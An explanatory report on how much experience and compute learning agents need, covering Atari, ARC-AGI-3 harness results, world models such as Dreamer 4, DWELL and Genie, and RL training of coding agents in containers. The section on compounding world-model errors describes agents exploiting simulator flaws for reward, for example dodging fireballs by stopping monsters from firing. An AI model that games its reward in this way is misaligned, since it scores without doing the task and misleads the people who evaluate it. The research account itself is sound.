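Suppose one learner needs the 100,000 steps of the Atari test and makes two updates per step, at 0.05 seconds each. Another needs 50 million steps, the 39 days of the older standard, but makes only 5,000 large updates, at 0.2 seconds each. (The update times are invented for the example.) With a simulator that produces 100,000 steps a second, the first learner takes one second to play and 2 hours 47 minutes to update. The second takes about 8 minutes to play and 17 to update, so it finishes in 25 minutes despite using 500 times as much experience.

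With one copy of the game running in real time, at 15 steps a second, the learner that needs less experience takes 4 hours 38 minutes and the one that needs more takes 39 days. They would finish in the same time if the game ran at about 5,500 steps a second, or 370 times real time, and above that speed the second learner would finish first. Atari simulators can run far faster. In 2022 EnvPool, which runs many games at once on ordinary processors, reached a million frames a second on a large machine, or 250,000 steps.

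OpenAI made the same trade with Dota when it chose the larger batch, which used more play but saved months.

The best algorithm for a fast simulator can therefore be a poor choice for a slow one. For example, Wu and colleagues publish a second version of WarpSAC for simulators that run on ordinary processors, and it keeps the safeguards against scarce data that the fast version drops. People always gather experience slowly because they can't practise in 4,096 places at once, so a brain that wasted experience to save thought would serve them poorly.

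### The words a child hears

The gap is widest for language models. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest for training language models on small amounts of text, estimate that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, or 26–91 million by the age of 13. The companies with the strongest current models mostly keep their figures secret, but Alibaba's Qwen3, released in 2025, was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 27 trillion words. That is 300,000 to a million times as many words as a 13-year-old has heard.

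Qwen3 can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about tax law and organic chemistry, which no 13-year-old can do. Much of its training text went toward knowledge that no individual has, so the ratio between these totals exaggerates how much less efficiently it learned any one thing.

BabyLM makes a fairer comparison by limiting entrants to its main track to 100 million words, about what a 13-year-old has heard. The organisers test the models mostly on grammar and simple understanding. In the first contest, in 2023, the best entries outscored some models trained on trillions of words, so grammar, at least, doesn't seem to require that many. But the winners went over the same text many times, as BBF does with its games, while a child hears most sentences once. Also, none of the entries could hold a conversation as a 13-year-old can.

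### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) tests how much experience a learner needs to work out an unfamiliar game. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, and nothing moves until the player acts. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures, and they assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as that objects persist and can collide. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

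The score depends on how many actions the player takes, and thinking between actions is free. For a level that people finish in h actions and the agent in a, the official scorer uses

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²),

as *VISTA* (2026) gives it. An agent that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. In practice, the official tests stop the agent after five times the human number. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1 to 5, so an agent that plays the first three levels as well as people do and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

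The human figures come from 486 members of the public tested at a centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two of them finished every level. The baseline h is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, so it excludes those who got stuck. The claim that humans solve 100% of the games means that each game was solved by at least two of the ten people who tried it.

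When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and carries its moves back. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both harnesses. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. With the Provider Adapter, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, and the system condensed long histories to fit the model's context window.

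| GPT-6 Astra setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum reasoning | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High reasoning | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| No reasoning setting | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory explains much of the gap between those headline figures. An agent that forgets why it took an action will repeat it. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it retained its reasoning and condensed its history. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% mixes the two harnesses. The fair comparison is on the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

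In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%. That would be a large improvement on the Standard harness but almost no change on the Provider Adapter.

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. The human baseline may have been easier to beat than it sounds, because the testers paid people $5 for each game solved and nothing for solving it in few moves, and a person who can click several times a second has little reason to think about each click. Astra could think at length before every action, so like BBF, it saved experience by using more compute. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, compared with less than $20 for a human player.

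### Which explanations survive a test?

Prior knowledge is the easiest explanation to test, because an experimenter can make it useless. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a simple platform game with ladders, spikes, a key and a princess to reach. People finished it in about two minutes without instructions. The team then changed the graphics but not the rules. Some versions replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks, while others made the background as busy as the objects, so that nothing stood out, or made identical things look different from place to place. People did worse when they couldn't tell what counted as an object than when they couldn't tell what each object was. They needed more than 20 minutes to finish the version that removed all these clues.

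A reinforcement-learning agent needed about four million steps, or some 37 hours of play, to solve the original game. It learned several of the altered versions about as quickly, because it had no prior expectations for the changes to violate. People were about a thousand times as fast as the agent with the normal pictures and about a hundred times as fast with the altered ones, so knowledge of how things look explains a factor of ten. Prior knowledge must also explain some of the remaining factor of a hundred, because the players still knew that games have goals, that keys move a character and that dying is bad. The agent is also an older one, and a current agent would presumably narrow the gap.

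In 2021, Tsividis and colleagues tested the same idea by giving such knowledge to a program. Their agent, EMPA, has a built-in assumption that the world contains objects, some of which act on their own goals. It works out the rules of each game and uses them to plan. Across 90 simple Atari-style games, it learned about as quickly as people did. However, it received the objects directly and didn't have to find them in an image.

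Where people get this knowledge is harder to establish. Evolution must have supplied some of it, since newborn babies turn towards faces and a foal can stand within hours of birth. But the human genome holds only about 6 billion bits, most of which have nothing to do with the brain, while the brain has something like 10^14 connections, so genes can't specify the strength of each one. Cannell makes this argument and concludes that evolution mostly set the size of the human brain and the length of its childhood. The numbers don't fully support that conclusion, because OpenAI Five stores a lot of skill in about 2.5 billion bits (159 million weights at 16 bits each). A genome has room for useful biases about objects and other minds, even if it has no room for facts about a game like *Bank Heist*.

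One experiment compared newborn animals with neural networks on equal terms. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) raised chicks from hatching in chambers where a single object appeared on a screen, then tested whether they recognised it from new angles. They recreated the chambers in a game engine, recorded what a chick would have seen and used the images to train standard vision networks. The networks passed the same test. In this narrow part of vision, the chicks didn't need less experience than the networks, so there is no gap to explain by evolution or a better learning rule.

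To explain why people need so few words to learn, Cannell starts with sensory data. He estimates that a child takes in about 10^15 bits through the senses in the first few years, and then learns from about 10^10 bits of language over decades. The first figure is plausible. If the eyes send the brain about 10 million bits a second, a common estimate, then 10^15 bits take nearly five years of waking life. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, at about 17 bits each, come to 6 × 10^14 bits. With sensory data included, the child and the model have taken in similar amounts of data, so the million-fold gap disappears.

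But some bits are more informative than others. One moment of vision looks much like the next, while text already summarizes what people saw and thought, as Cannell grants. He also mentions Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and later wrote books. Children born blind are a broader test. They lack most of the 10^15 bits, and some start talking a little late, but they generally learn to speak as well as other children and use words like "look" sensibly. If vision were the main reason children need so few words, blind children should need many more. Touch, hearing and movement may still matter a great deal, because blind children have all three.

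Instruction explains more of why people need less experience in some skills than in others. A driving instructor can tell a learner to slow down before a bend, so the learner doesn't have to leave the road to find out why. Cannell goes further, arguing that the written record compresses the experience of everyone who has lived and that schools pick out the most useful part. An educated person therefore learns indirectly from billions of lives, while an animal with as large a brain learns only from its own. People were anatomically modern long before they had calculus, which fits this argument, but comparing humans with other animals isn't a controlled test because they differ in more than schooling. Teaching also can't account for everything, since the players of ARC-AGI-3 and of Dubey and colleagues' game learned within minutes without instructions.

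The remaining explanation is that people have a better learning rule. Atari 100k shows how much difference one could make, because the amount of experience is fixed and the agents start with no knowledge. Ye and colleagues report that EfficientZero came close to DQN's performance with one five-hundredth of the data. Changes to the network and how it learns produced this 500-fold reduction, which is about half the thousand-fold gap in Dubey and colleagues' game. Brains may use tricks that engineers haven't found. Their size may also help, since the brain has more connections than any current network has weights, and larger language models learn more from each token. But nobody knows the brain's learning rule or can test it on a blank brain with two hours of *Breakout*. Nobody has therefore measured directly how good the rule is, and for now "a better learning rule" mostly means whatever the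 other explanations don't cover.

### A new game or a whole childhood

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 change the first half of the comparison. A pretrained model adapts to a new game within its context, the text and images it is currently working from, without changing its weights. Like the human players, it starts with a lot of general knowledge and has to learn only what is specific to that game. Astra also took notes, as a person might. ARC Prize found that it wrote down objects, rules and plans in its own compact shorthand and updated them as it played. DeepMind's AdA agents adapted in a similar way, but only in the kind of world they had trained in.

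For short puzzles with fixed rules, a pretrained model can now learn a new task from as little experience as a typical successful person, if it can keep its reasoning between turns. This may not hold for new tasks in general. ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, and people usually finish one in under ten minutes. In the household contest, where a mistake can knock a pan off the stove, what the same model learned with one robot base and set of cameras didn't carry over to another, whereas people can still cook when they change glasses.

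The games may also have been less new to Astra than they seem. Developers can train a model on thousands of imitations of a test without using the real one. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this had happened, on purpose or not, with the two earlier ARC tests. As evidence, it reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' numbering of colours in its reasoning although nobody had mentioned it. The third test's private games deliberately differ from its public ones, which makes this kind of preparation harder but not impossible. If Astra had practised on many similar games, part of its efficiency came from that practice, as it does for people who play a lot of games.

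ARC-AGI-3 measures the equivalent of a human apprentice's first ten minutes, so it doesn't show how well models learn skills that take months or years. An apprentice builds on each month's learning in the next, but a model loses what it learned in its context when the context is cleared, unless something saves it as notes or trains it into the weights.

This is only weak evidence about learning everything from birth. Astra could pick up a game in a few dozen moves because it already knew an enormous amount from its training, which presumably used at least as much text as Qwen3's. That training could have been a hundred thousand times less efficient than a child's learning, or about as efficient, with Astra having learned far more. To find out which, researchers would have to train a model from random weights on roughly what one child sees, hears and does, then test it on what that child can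 do.

The nearest attempt to train a model on a child's experience used very little of it. Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera worn by one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1% of the child's waking hours. When asked to match a word to one of four pictures, the network was right 62% of the time, against 25% for guessing. It learned to link words to objects such as a ball or a cot, but it did not learn to speak. Nobody has yet trained a model on the other 99% of a child's waking hours to see how few words it would then need.

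## Does practising inside a learned world model save time or compute?

When a game or a robot runs too slowly and engineers can't speed it up, they can train a neural network, called a world model, to imitate it and let the agent practise in the imitation. The world model takes a situation and an action and predicts what happens next. EfficientZero uses one to look a few moves ahead in Atari games. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind agent that does all its trial and error inside its world model and plays the real game only when the team tests it.

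In Minecraft, players dig, build and make tools in a world of blocks. To get a diamond, a player has to cut wood, make a wooden pickaxe, mine stone to make a stone pickaxe, mine and smelt iron to make an iron one, and then dig deep. Experienced players take 20 minutes on average, or about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

### From recordings to imagined practice

Dreamer 4 learns from 2,541 hours of play by contractors whom OpenAI paid for an earlier project. The recordings contain 20 frames of video a second, along with every key press and mouse movement. Training goes as follows:

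1. A network with 400 million weights learns to compress the video. It turns each frame, about 690,000 numbers, into 8,192 numbers from which it can redraw the picture. During training it sees each picture with a random part missing, sometimes as much as 90%, so it has to learn what usually goes with what.
2. A network with 1.6 billion weights learns to predict the next compressed frame from the last 9.6 seconds of frames and actions. This is the world model.
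3. The team adds small outputs to the world model, which choose an action and predict the reward for each of 20 tasks, such as chopping a log or making a furnace. These outputs also learn from the recordings, so at this stage the agent imitates human players.
4. The agent practises. Starting from a recorded moment, the policy chooses an action, the world model predicts the next frame, the reward output scores it, and the cycle repeats. Actions that turn out better than expected become more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the imitation policy.

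The imagined episodes are short, so a value estimate stands in for later rewards, as in OpenAI Five's training. Practice changes only the policy and the value estimate, not the world model. The system doesn't need to draw the imagined frames, because the policy works directly from the compressed versions.

### Four passes per frame

Each predicted frame starts as random noise, which the network gradually turns into a picture. To learn this, it practises on mixtures

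z̃ = (1 − τ) × noise + τ × frame,

where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean frame), and it has to work out the clean frame from the mixture. To generate a new frame, it starts at τ = 0 and moves a small step towards its best guess, then guesses again from there. Each step requires a pass through the whole network. Models of this kind typically take 64 steps or more, and at 64 steps the team's starting design produced 0.8 frames a second on an H100, a twenty-fifth of the game's speed.

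Cutting the number of steps to four made generation 11 times as fast but ruined the picture. When the network starts from pure noise, its best guess is a blurred average of everything that might come next, and a large step keeps much of that blur. So Hafner and colleagues give the network the size of its next step as an input, and train it so that one large step gives the same result as two steps of half the size. Once the network has learned this for small steps, it can learn it for steps twice as large, and so on.

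On a standard measure of the difference between generated and real video, where lower is better, 64 steps scored 306, four ordinary steps scored 875, and four steps trained in this way scored 329. Further changes lowered the score to 57 and raised the speed to 21 frames a second. Letting only one layer in four use information from earlier frames was one of the most useful changes for speed.

### Seven diamonds in a thousand hours

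The team tested the agent in the real game for 1,000 one-hour episodes. Each episode began in a new random world with an empty inventory. The table compares Dreamer 4 with agents trained only to imitate the same recordings.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, starting from random weights | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Imitation, starting from Gemma 3, a pretrained model for images and text | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% |
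| Imitation, starting from the world model | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Dreamer 4: the same, plus imagined practice | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

Most of the improvement in how often the agent obtained an iron pickaxe came before it practised inside the world model. Learning to predict the video gave the network a representation of the game that made imitation much easier. Practice then raised the success rate from 16.9% to 29% and cut the average time to reach the pickaxe in successful episodes from 17 minutes to 13.3.

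The diamonds are weaker evidence, because 0.7% is only seven episodes. If practice had made no difference, there would still be about a 1 in 128 chance that all seven went to the practised agent. In those episodes the agent took 20.7 minutes on average to get a diamond, about as long as an experienced person needs, but it got none in the other 993 hours.

The agent also had help with planning during the test, when it followed a hand-written list of 25 tasks from the first log to the diamond. Its training discounted rewards so steeply that a reward 50 seconds away counted for about 5% of its value, so the agent learned to carry out each task but not to plan the whole 20 minutes.

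### Hours that can't be compared

OpenAI had collected the recordings for VPT (Video PreTraining, 2022). It used them to train a network that predicts which keys a player pressed, ran this network on 270,000 hours of YouTube videos, and trained an agent to imitate the players using the predicted key presses. The strongest version then practised in the real game. Dreamer 3, the predecessor of Dreamer 4, also uses a world model, but it learned from its own play, without human recordings. Hafner and colleagues give the following figures.

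| Agent | Human play watched | Practice in the real game | Controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, imitation only | 270,000 hours | none | mouse and keyboard | sticks in 53% of episodes, no pickaxes |
| VPT, with practice | 270,000 hours | 194,000 hours | mouse and keyboard | diamonds and diamond pickaxes |
| Dreamer 3 | none | 1,400 hours | simplified crafting | diamonds |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours | none | mouse and keyboard | diamonds in 0.7% of episodes |

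VPT watched 31 years of play and practised for 22 years, Dreamer 3 practised for 58 days, and Dreamer 4 watched for 106 days. These totals are not directly comparable because the agents use different controls and learn from different kinds of experience. Dreamer 3 can make an item with a single command and receives a list of what it is carrying, while the others have to open a menu and drag the ingredients into place with the mouse. An hour of watching a competent player also contains far more useful behaviour than an hour of a beginner's practice, though the beginner learns what its own mistakes lead to.

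The totals for both Dreamer agents leave out their imagined practice, which uses compute but no interaction with the game. The human figure of 20 minutes is how long someone who already knows Minecraft takes to find one diamond. It excludes the hours spent learning the game, so it can't be compared with any of the training totals.

Hafner and colleagues trained the world model on all 2,541 hours of video but gave it the players' actions, such as key presses, for only 100 of those hours. It predicted the effects of actions almost as well as when it had all the actions. It kept 85% of the benefit of the full action data by one measure of picture accuracy, and all of it by another. Learning a world from ordinary video may therefore require few hours with recorded actions, at least when those hours and the rest of the video come from the same game.

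### The price of an imagined hour

A single H100 runs one interactive copy of the imagined game at 21 frames a second, which is 1.05 times real time because Minecraft updates 20 times a second. An hour of experience therefore costs slightly less than an hour of H100 time. It costs $2.24 at the March contract price of $2.35 an hour and $4.29 at Nebius's October price of $4.50.

Generating OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of Dota experience with a world model that runs at exactly real time on one GPU would take about 390 million GPU-hours (380 million at 21 frames a second), or roughly $0.9 billion to $1.7 billion. Finishing in a month would take more than half a million H100s. The processor time to run Dota itself came to about $12 million at current prices, so a world model as slow as Dreamer 4's would cost around a hundred times as much as running the game. The costs are closer for the household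 robot simulator from the second section, which cost a little over $2 per simulated hour.

The 21 frames a second are for one stream that a person can play in, whereas a training system can generate many episodes side by side. This helps a video model less than it helps a language model, because each video frame is already 256 tokens that go through the network together. With four passes per frame, the arithmetic comes to about

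2 × 1.6 billion × 256 × 4 ≈ 3.3 × 10^12 FLOP per frame.

At 21 frames a second, that is about 7% of an H100's peak. If batching raised utilisation to 40%, as in a well-tuned training run, one chip would produce experience at about six times real time, and the 45,000 years would take 65 million GPU-hours, or about $150 million at the lower price. These figures are estimated from the size of the network, not measured, and they leave out the compute for attention over earlier frames and for updating the policy.

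Dreamer 4 saves little computation by not turning each predicted frame back into an image. Doing so would add less than a fifth to the arithmetic, by the same kind of count, so a larger saving has to come from predicting less.

### Imagining without pictures

*Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes DWELL, a system that predicts only a short summary of the next situation. It starts from Qwen2.5-VL, a pretrained image-and-text model with 3 billion weights. The team keeps these weights fixed and adds two small sets of trainable ones, one to turn the model into a world model and the other to turn it into a policy.

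DWELL summarises a situation as 36 vectors. After each real action, the model computes them twice, once with the new image and once without it, and training moves the version predicted without the image towards the version computed with it. A summary that never changed would be easy to predict but useless, so the summary must also match how a separate vision network describes the image. The policy then practises on chains of predicted summaries, without any images.

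In the four environments where compute was measured, a complete training run with DWELL, including real play and updates, took 38–58% fewer GPU-hours than one with AdaWorld, a world model that generates images. DWELL also took fewer GPU-hours than PPO and its variant GRPO, which practise only in the real environment. LeWorldModel, a simpler world model that, like DWELL, doesn't generate images, took even fewer but learned less.

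The saving per imagined step may be much larger than these totals suggest, because they include real play and network updates, which take compute whether or not the world model generates images. Passing 36 vectors through 3 billion weights takes about 2 × 10^11 FLOP, a fifteenth of what Dreamer 4 uses for one frame. A step in DWELL is also a whole move, such as pushing a box one square. If a move counts as one second of experience, an imagined hour takes over a hundred times less arithmetic than in Dreamer 4, even if choosing each action takes a second pass. But a box puzzle on a six-by-six board has far less to predict than Minecraft.

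With the same amount of real practice, DWELL solved 53% of the box puzzles, while PPO solved 29% and GRPO 21%. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, DWELL reached the goal 51% of the time, compared with 22% for PPO and 19% for GRPO. It did much worse than GRPO in navigation (39% compared with 73%). Li, Bai and colleagues think this is because the current view usually shows where to go next, so imagining the future adds little. DWELL did better than GRPO on long household tasks (18% compared with 10%), but each of those tests had only 20 episodes. These results all come from one fairly small model.

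### Errors that grow and errors that pay

A world model's prediction becomes part of the input for its next prediction, so mistakes build up. Suppose one frame in a thousand contains a serious mistake. At 20 frames a second, 82% of ten-second episodes, 30% of one-minute episodes and practically no hour-long episodes would be free of serious mistakes.

Dreamer 4 reduces the effect of its world model's errors by starting every imagined episode from a real recorded moment. It also adds a little noise to the earlier frames during generation, so that small flaws in them matter less. But the world model can use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, so a player who turns away from a furnace for longer than that may turn back to find something else there. A person playing inside the world model completed 14 of 16 short tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, although items in the inventory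 sometimes changed by themselves. Only five of the tasks could be completed in Oasis, the best earlier Minecraft model.

Oasis wrongly added large structures after the player had placed a few blocks. A human player might just find this odd, but an agent rewarded for building would learn to place a few blocks and wait for the model to add the rest. Reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that earns reward, including behaviour that exploits errors in the world model, and a policy that depends on such an error fails in the real world.

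In one of the first experiments of this kind, *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned imitation of a level of the video game Doom. The agent exploited the imitation's mistakes by moving in ways that kept the monsters from firing at all. When the team made the imitation more predictable, agents survived for 2,086 of 2,100 time steps inside it but only 193 in the real game, no better than random play. More randomness in the predictions made the imitation harder to play in, but also left fewer reliable mistakes to exploit, and agents survived for 918 steps inside it and 1,092 in the real game.

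Dreamer 4 has two protections against this. Its world model learns to predict from ordinary play rather than selected successes, which would teach it that whatever a player attempts usually works. The penalty for departing from human behaviour also keeps the policy near situations that the recordings cover. As a result, the agent can't easily discover a strategy that no recorded player came close to using.

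DWELL's imagined episodes are only 4 moves long in the puzzles and 15 in the household tasks. In the puzzles, the system also undoes any policy update that makes the agent worse at ranking actions from real play. More importantly, it keeps collecting real experience and using it to correct the world model. When the team froze the world model after its initial training, the agent learned about as well at first but soon stopped improving, probably because it had reached situations that the world model's training had barely covered. A learned world model can therefore reduce the amount of real practice an agent needs, but the agent will probably still need some to keep improving.

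### Worlds made to order

Dreamer 4's world model simulates only one game. Google DeepMind's Genie models generate a new world from a description, which would remove the need to build a simulator for every skill. Google DeepMind (2024) showed SIMA, its agent for following instructions in 3D games, opening doors in a world made by Genie 2. Those worlds lasted 10 to 20 seconds, and the demonstration didn't test whether SIMA learned anything in them.

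Genie 3 followed in August 2025, running at 24 frames a second in 720p. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes and retain details of a place for up to a minute. The Tech Portal's *Google newly released Genie 3 can create virtual environments from text prompts* (2025) reports that SIMA completed tasks of several steps, such as finding objects in a warehouse. The article says that DeepMind used Genie 3 to "train" SIMA, but it reports only completed tasks, with no before-and-after scores. Genie 3 also offers agents only camera movement and one general "interact" button, so Hafner and colleagues could not include it in their Minecraft comparison.

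The best evidence of learning in a Genie world comes from SIMA 2, an agent that DeepMind announced in November 2025 and built on its Gemini language model. In SIMA 2's self-improvement procedure, Gemini sets tasks and scores the agent's attempts, which then become training data for the next version. DeepMind said that it had also used this procedure in worlds made by Genie 3. This is the developer's own account, and it doesn't show whether practising in an ordinary game would have taught the agent more for the same time or compute.

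DeepMind released Genie 4 to a small group of testers on 27 October 2026. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* reports that it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as its predecessor. This seems to conflict with the "several minutes" that DeepMind claimed for Genie 3, but the figures may refer to different things, such as visual memory or session length. The Hans India's *Google Genie 4 Turns Text Into Interactive Worlds* describes the two minutes as session length and adds that objects may change or disappear in longer sessions.

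| World model | Frames per second | Hardware per stream | How long it lasts | Have agents improved inside it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameNGen (Doom, 2024) | 20 | one TPU | testers saw clips of up to 3.2 seconds | not its purpose |
| Dreamer 4 (Minecraft, 2025) | 21 | one H100 | remembers 9.6 seconds | yes, in tests on the real game |
| Genie 3 (2025) | 24 | undisclosed | several minutes, remembers about one | yes, by DeepMind's account of SIMA 2 |
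| Genie 4 (2026) | "real time" | undisclosed | up to two minutes | no published result |

The GameNGen row comes from Clark's *Import AI 384*, which also reports that people picked out the real game from such clips only 58–60% of the time. It is much easier for a learned model to look right for three seconds than to stay right for a whole practice session.

Training agents in Genie 4 is still a prospect. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* reports that DeepMind says such worlds could train agents like SIMA. It also describes an experiment in which a Gemini model broke a robot's task into steps and Genie 4 simulated them. Gemini also monitors and steers each scene between the user's inputs, according to DeepMind's article as quoted in NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4* (2026), so running Genie 4 takes compute for at least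 two large models. Outsiders cannot calculate what an hour costs without hardware figures, but Hafner and colleagues write that general video models often need many GPUs for a single scene. If Genie 4 needed eight H100s, an hour would cost $19 to $36.

### When a learned world pays for itself

Suppose that n agents each need R hours in the real environment at a price of r an hour, or M hours in a learned one at a price of m. If recording the data and training the world model cost F, the learned world is cheaper when

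F + n × M × m < n × R × r.

At the processor prices used earlier, r is about $0.03 for Dota, so a world model at $2 an hour can't save money. A real robot with a person watching it might cost $30 an hour (an invented but modest figure). At Dreamer 4's price, more than ten imagined hours would cost less than one of those real hours, before counting F.

Practising in a learned world model can save wall-clock time even when each simulation runs only at real-time speed, because many can run at once. A laboratory with ten robots collects ten hours of experience per hour, but with a thousand rented chips it could simulate a thousand hours in the same time. Simulated episodes can also start partway through a task, as they do in Go-Explore. These benefits last only while the world model stays accurate, which is currently for seconds or minutes.

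F matters less when several agents share one world model. Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025), in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, trained groups of eight agents with different habits to play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks deliver soup together. The aim was to let another agent learn to work with unfamiliar partners. Earlier methods train every agent from scratch and make it play with all the previous ones, so each new agent needs more steps than the last. With a shared world model, the first agent needed more real steps than usual, but the later ones needed far fewer, and the total grew only in proportion to the size of the group. However, Overcooked takes little compute to run, so reducing the number of real steps may not save time or compute overall.

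The quality of the agents depended on what the world model had to predict. When Loo and colleagues added the world model to a method that trains partners only to play well, an agent that learned with those partners delivered about six dishes per game, as many as without the world model. They also added it to a method that rewards each new partner for acting differently from the earlier ones, which requires accurate probabilities for every earlier partner's actions in every imagined situation. An agent that learned with those partners delivered 3.4 dishes per game, compared with 6.3 when the partners trained in the real game. The team suspects that the model's errors compounded.

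## What changes when the agent is a pretrained language model doing computer work?

Developers who train agents for programming or office work seldom need a neural network to simulate the environment, because they can copy the real software exactly. The agent starts as a language model already trained on trillions of words of human text, rather than from random weights, and then learns by trial and error. This is now the main way to build agents that use computers.

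### One attempt at fixing a bug

Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, describe a training system for coding agents built at Huawei. The agent is Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion weights that uses about 3 billion of them for each token. Its tasks come from real open-source projects, and one attempt goes as follows:

1. The system starts a container, an isolated copy of a Linux computer that holds the project's code and the packages it depends on.
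2. The agent reads a description of the problem and asks to see some files. A harness, such as OpenHands or Claude Code, runs each command and returns the output as text.
3. The agent edits the code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. With OpenHands, an attempt took about 47 of these turns early in training and 83 by the end.
4. The system runs tests on the result. The reward is 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't.

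Du and colleagues timed 3,699 attempts with OpenHands.

| Stage | Average | Slowest 1% take longer than |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the container | 22 seconds | 4.6 minutes |
| Starting the harness | 4 seconds | 8 seconds |
| The agent's work | 14 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Running the tests | 36 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Scheduling and cleaning up | 20 seconds | 16 minutes |
| Whole attempt | 15 minutes | 53 minutes |

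The agent's work takes 91% of the time, which includes writing tokens and waiting for commands to finish. With a large model, writing tokens usually takes longer. With a small model on fast chips, waiting for the software can take longer, as *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) found when training an agent to use desktop programs. For agents that work by looking at the screen, taking a screenshot, reading it, clicking and redrawing commonly take 0.5 to 2 seconds together, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), so 100 clicks add 50 to 200 seconds.

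The agent attempts each task eight times, and the training algorithm compares the attempts with one another. Attempt i, with reward r_i, gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If two attempts out of eight succeed, the algorithm makes the actions in those two more likely and the actions in the other six less likely, weighting each success three times as heavily as each failure. It doesn't need a value estimate, but it gives every token in a successful attempt the same credit, including tokens that didn't contribute to the success. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

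Du and colleagues went through 2,699 tasks three times, which makes about 65,000 attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of bug fixes, the share that the agent solved rose from 64.0% to 70.4% with OpenHands, and from 57.2% to 66.6% with another harness, OpenCode. (OpenAI said in February 2026 that this benchmark had stopped being a good measure of coding ability, partly because models had seen some of its problems. That matters less for comparing one model before and after training.)

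At 15 minutes each, 65,000 attempts add up to less than two years of experience, compared with 9,500 years for GigaFlow's drivers. In a separate test, the system made about one update an hour. At that rate, the whole run would take a little over five days, with about 130 attempts running at once.

### Why the software won't run a thousand times faster

A code repository doesn't change while the model generates its next action, but the programs inside the container still run at their normal speed. Engineers can't move them to a GPU as they did with simulations of walking robots, because the copies don't all do the same thing at once. One container may be compiling C++ while another installs a Python package and a third waits for a database. *KLong* (2026), which trains agents on extremely long tasks, manages more than 25,000 different container images. Someone would also have to rewrite the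 operating system and all of those programs for the GPU.

Some containers need a GPU for the task itself. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) gives every attempt a fresh copy of a research workstation with Nvidia's GPU software and a standard set of machine-learning tools.

Engineers can run more containers and start them sooner. Du and colleagues built the container images in advance, which made set-up a median of 33 times as fast. Set-up now takes only 2.3% of the time for an attempt, so eliminating it would barely shorten training.

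Labs have gone much further in running more containers at once. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, ran up to 32,000 environments on about 400 machines to train a model with 560 billion weights (*LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026)). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of containers running at once in a single cluster. By September, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), demand had grown to millions of containers, and one machine could hold more than 2,500 live containers, up from about 1,000. At that density, a million containers would fit on 400 machines. This is possible because a container does almost nothing while its agent is writing, and because DeepSeek's count includes everything from a single function call to a full software project.

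At this scale, routine infrastructure limits how many containers can run. *K2-Horizon* (2026) used 4,000 containers, with 32 attempts per task. The main obstacle to running more was Amazon's default networking software, which couldn't assign network addresses to new containers fast enough.

### Waiting for the slowest attempt

Suppose that 512 attempts start together and the update waits for all of them. The average attempt takes 15 minutes, but about five will still be running after 53 minutes, so more than 70% of the reserved capacity goes unused. Du and colleagues had this problem while screening tasks in batches. The whole batch had to wait for the last few attempts 31 times, for a median of 39 minutes and once for more than two hours.

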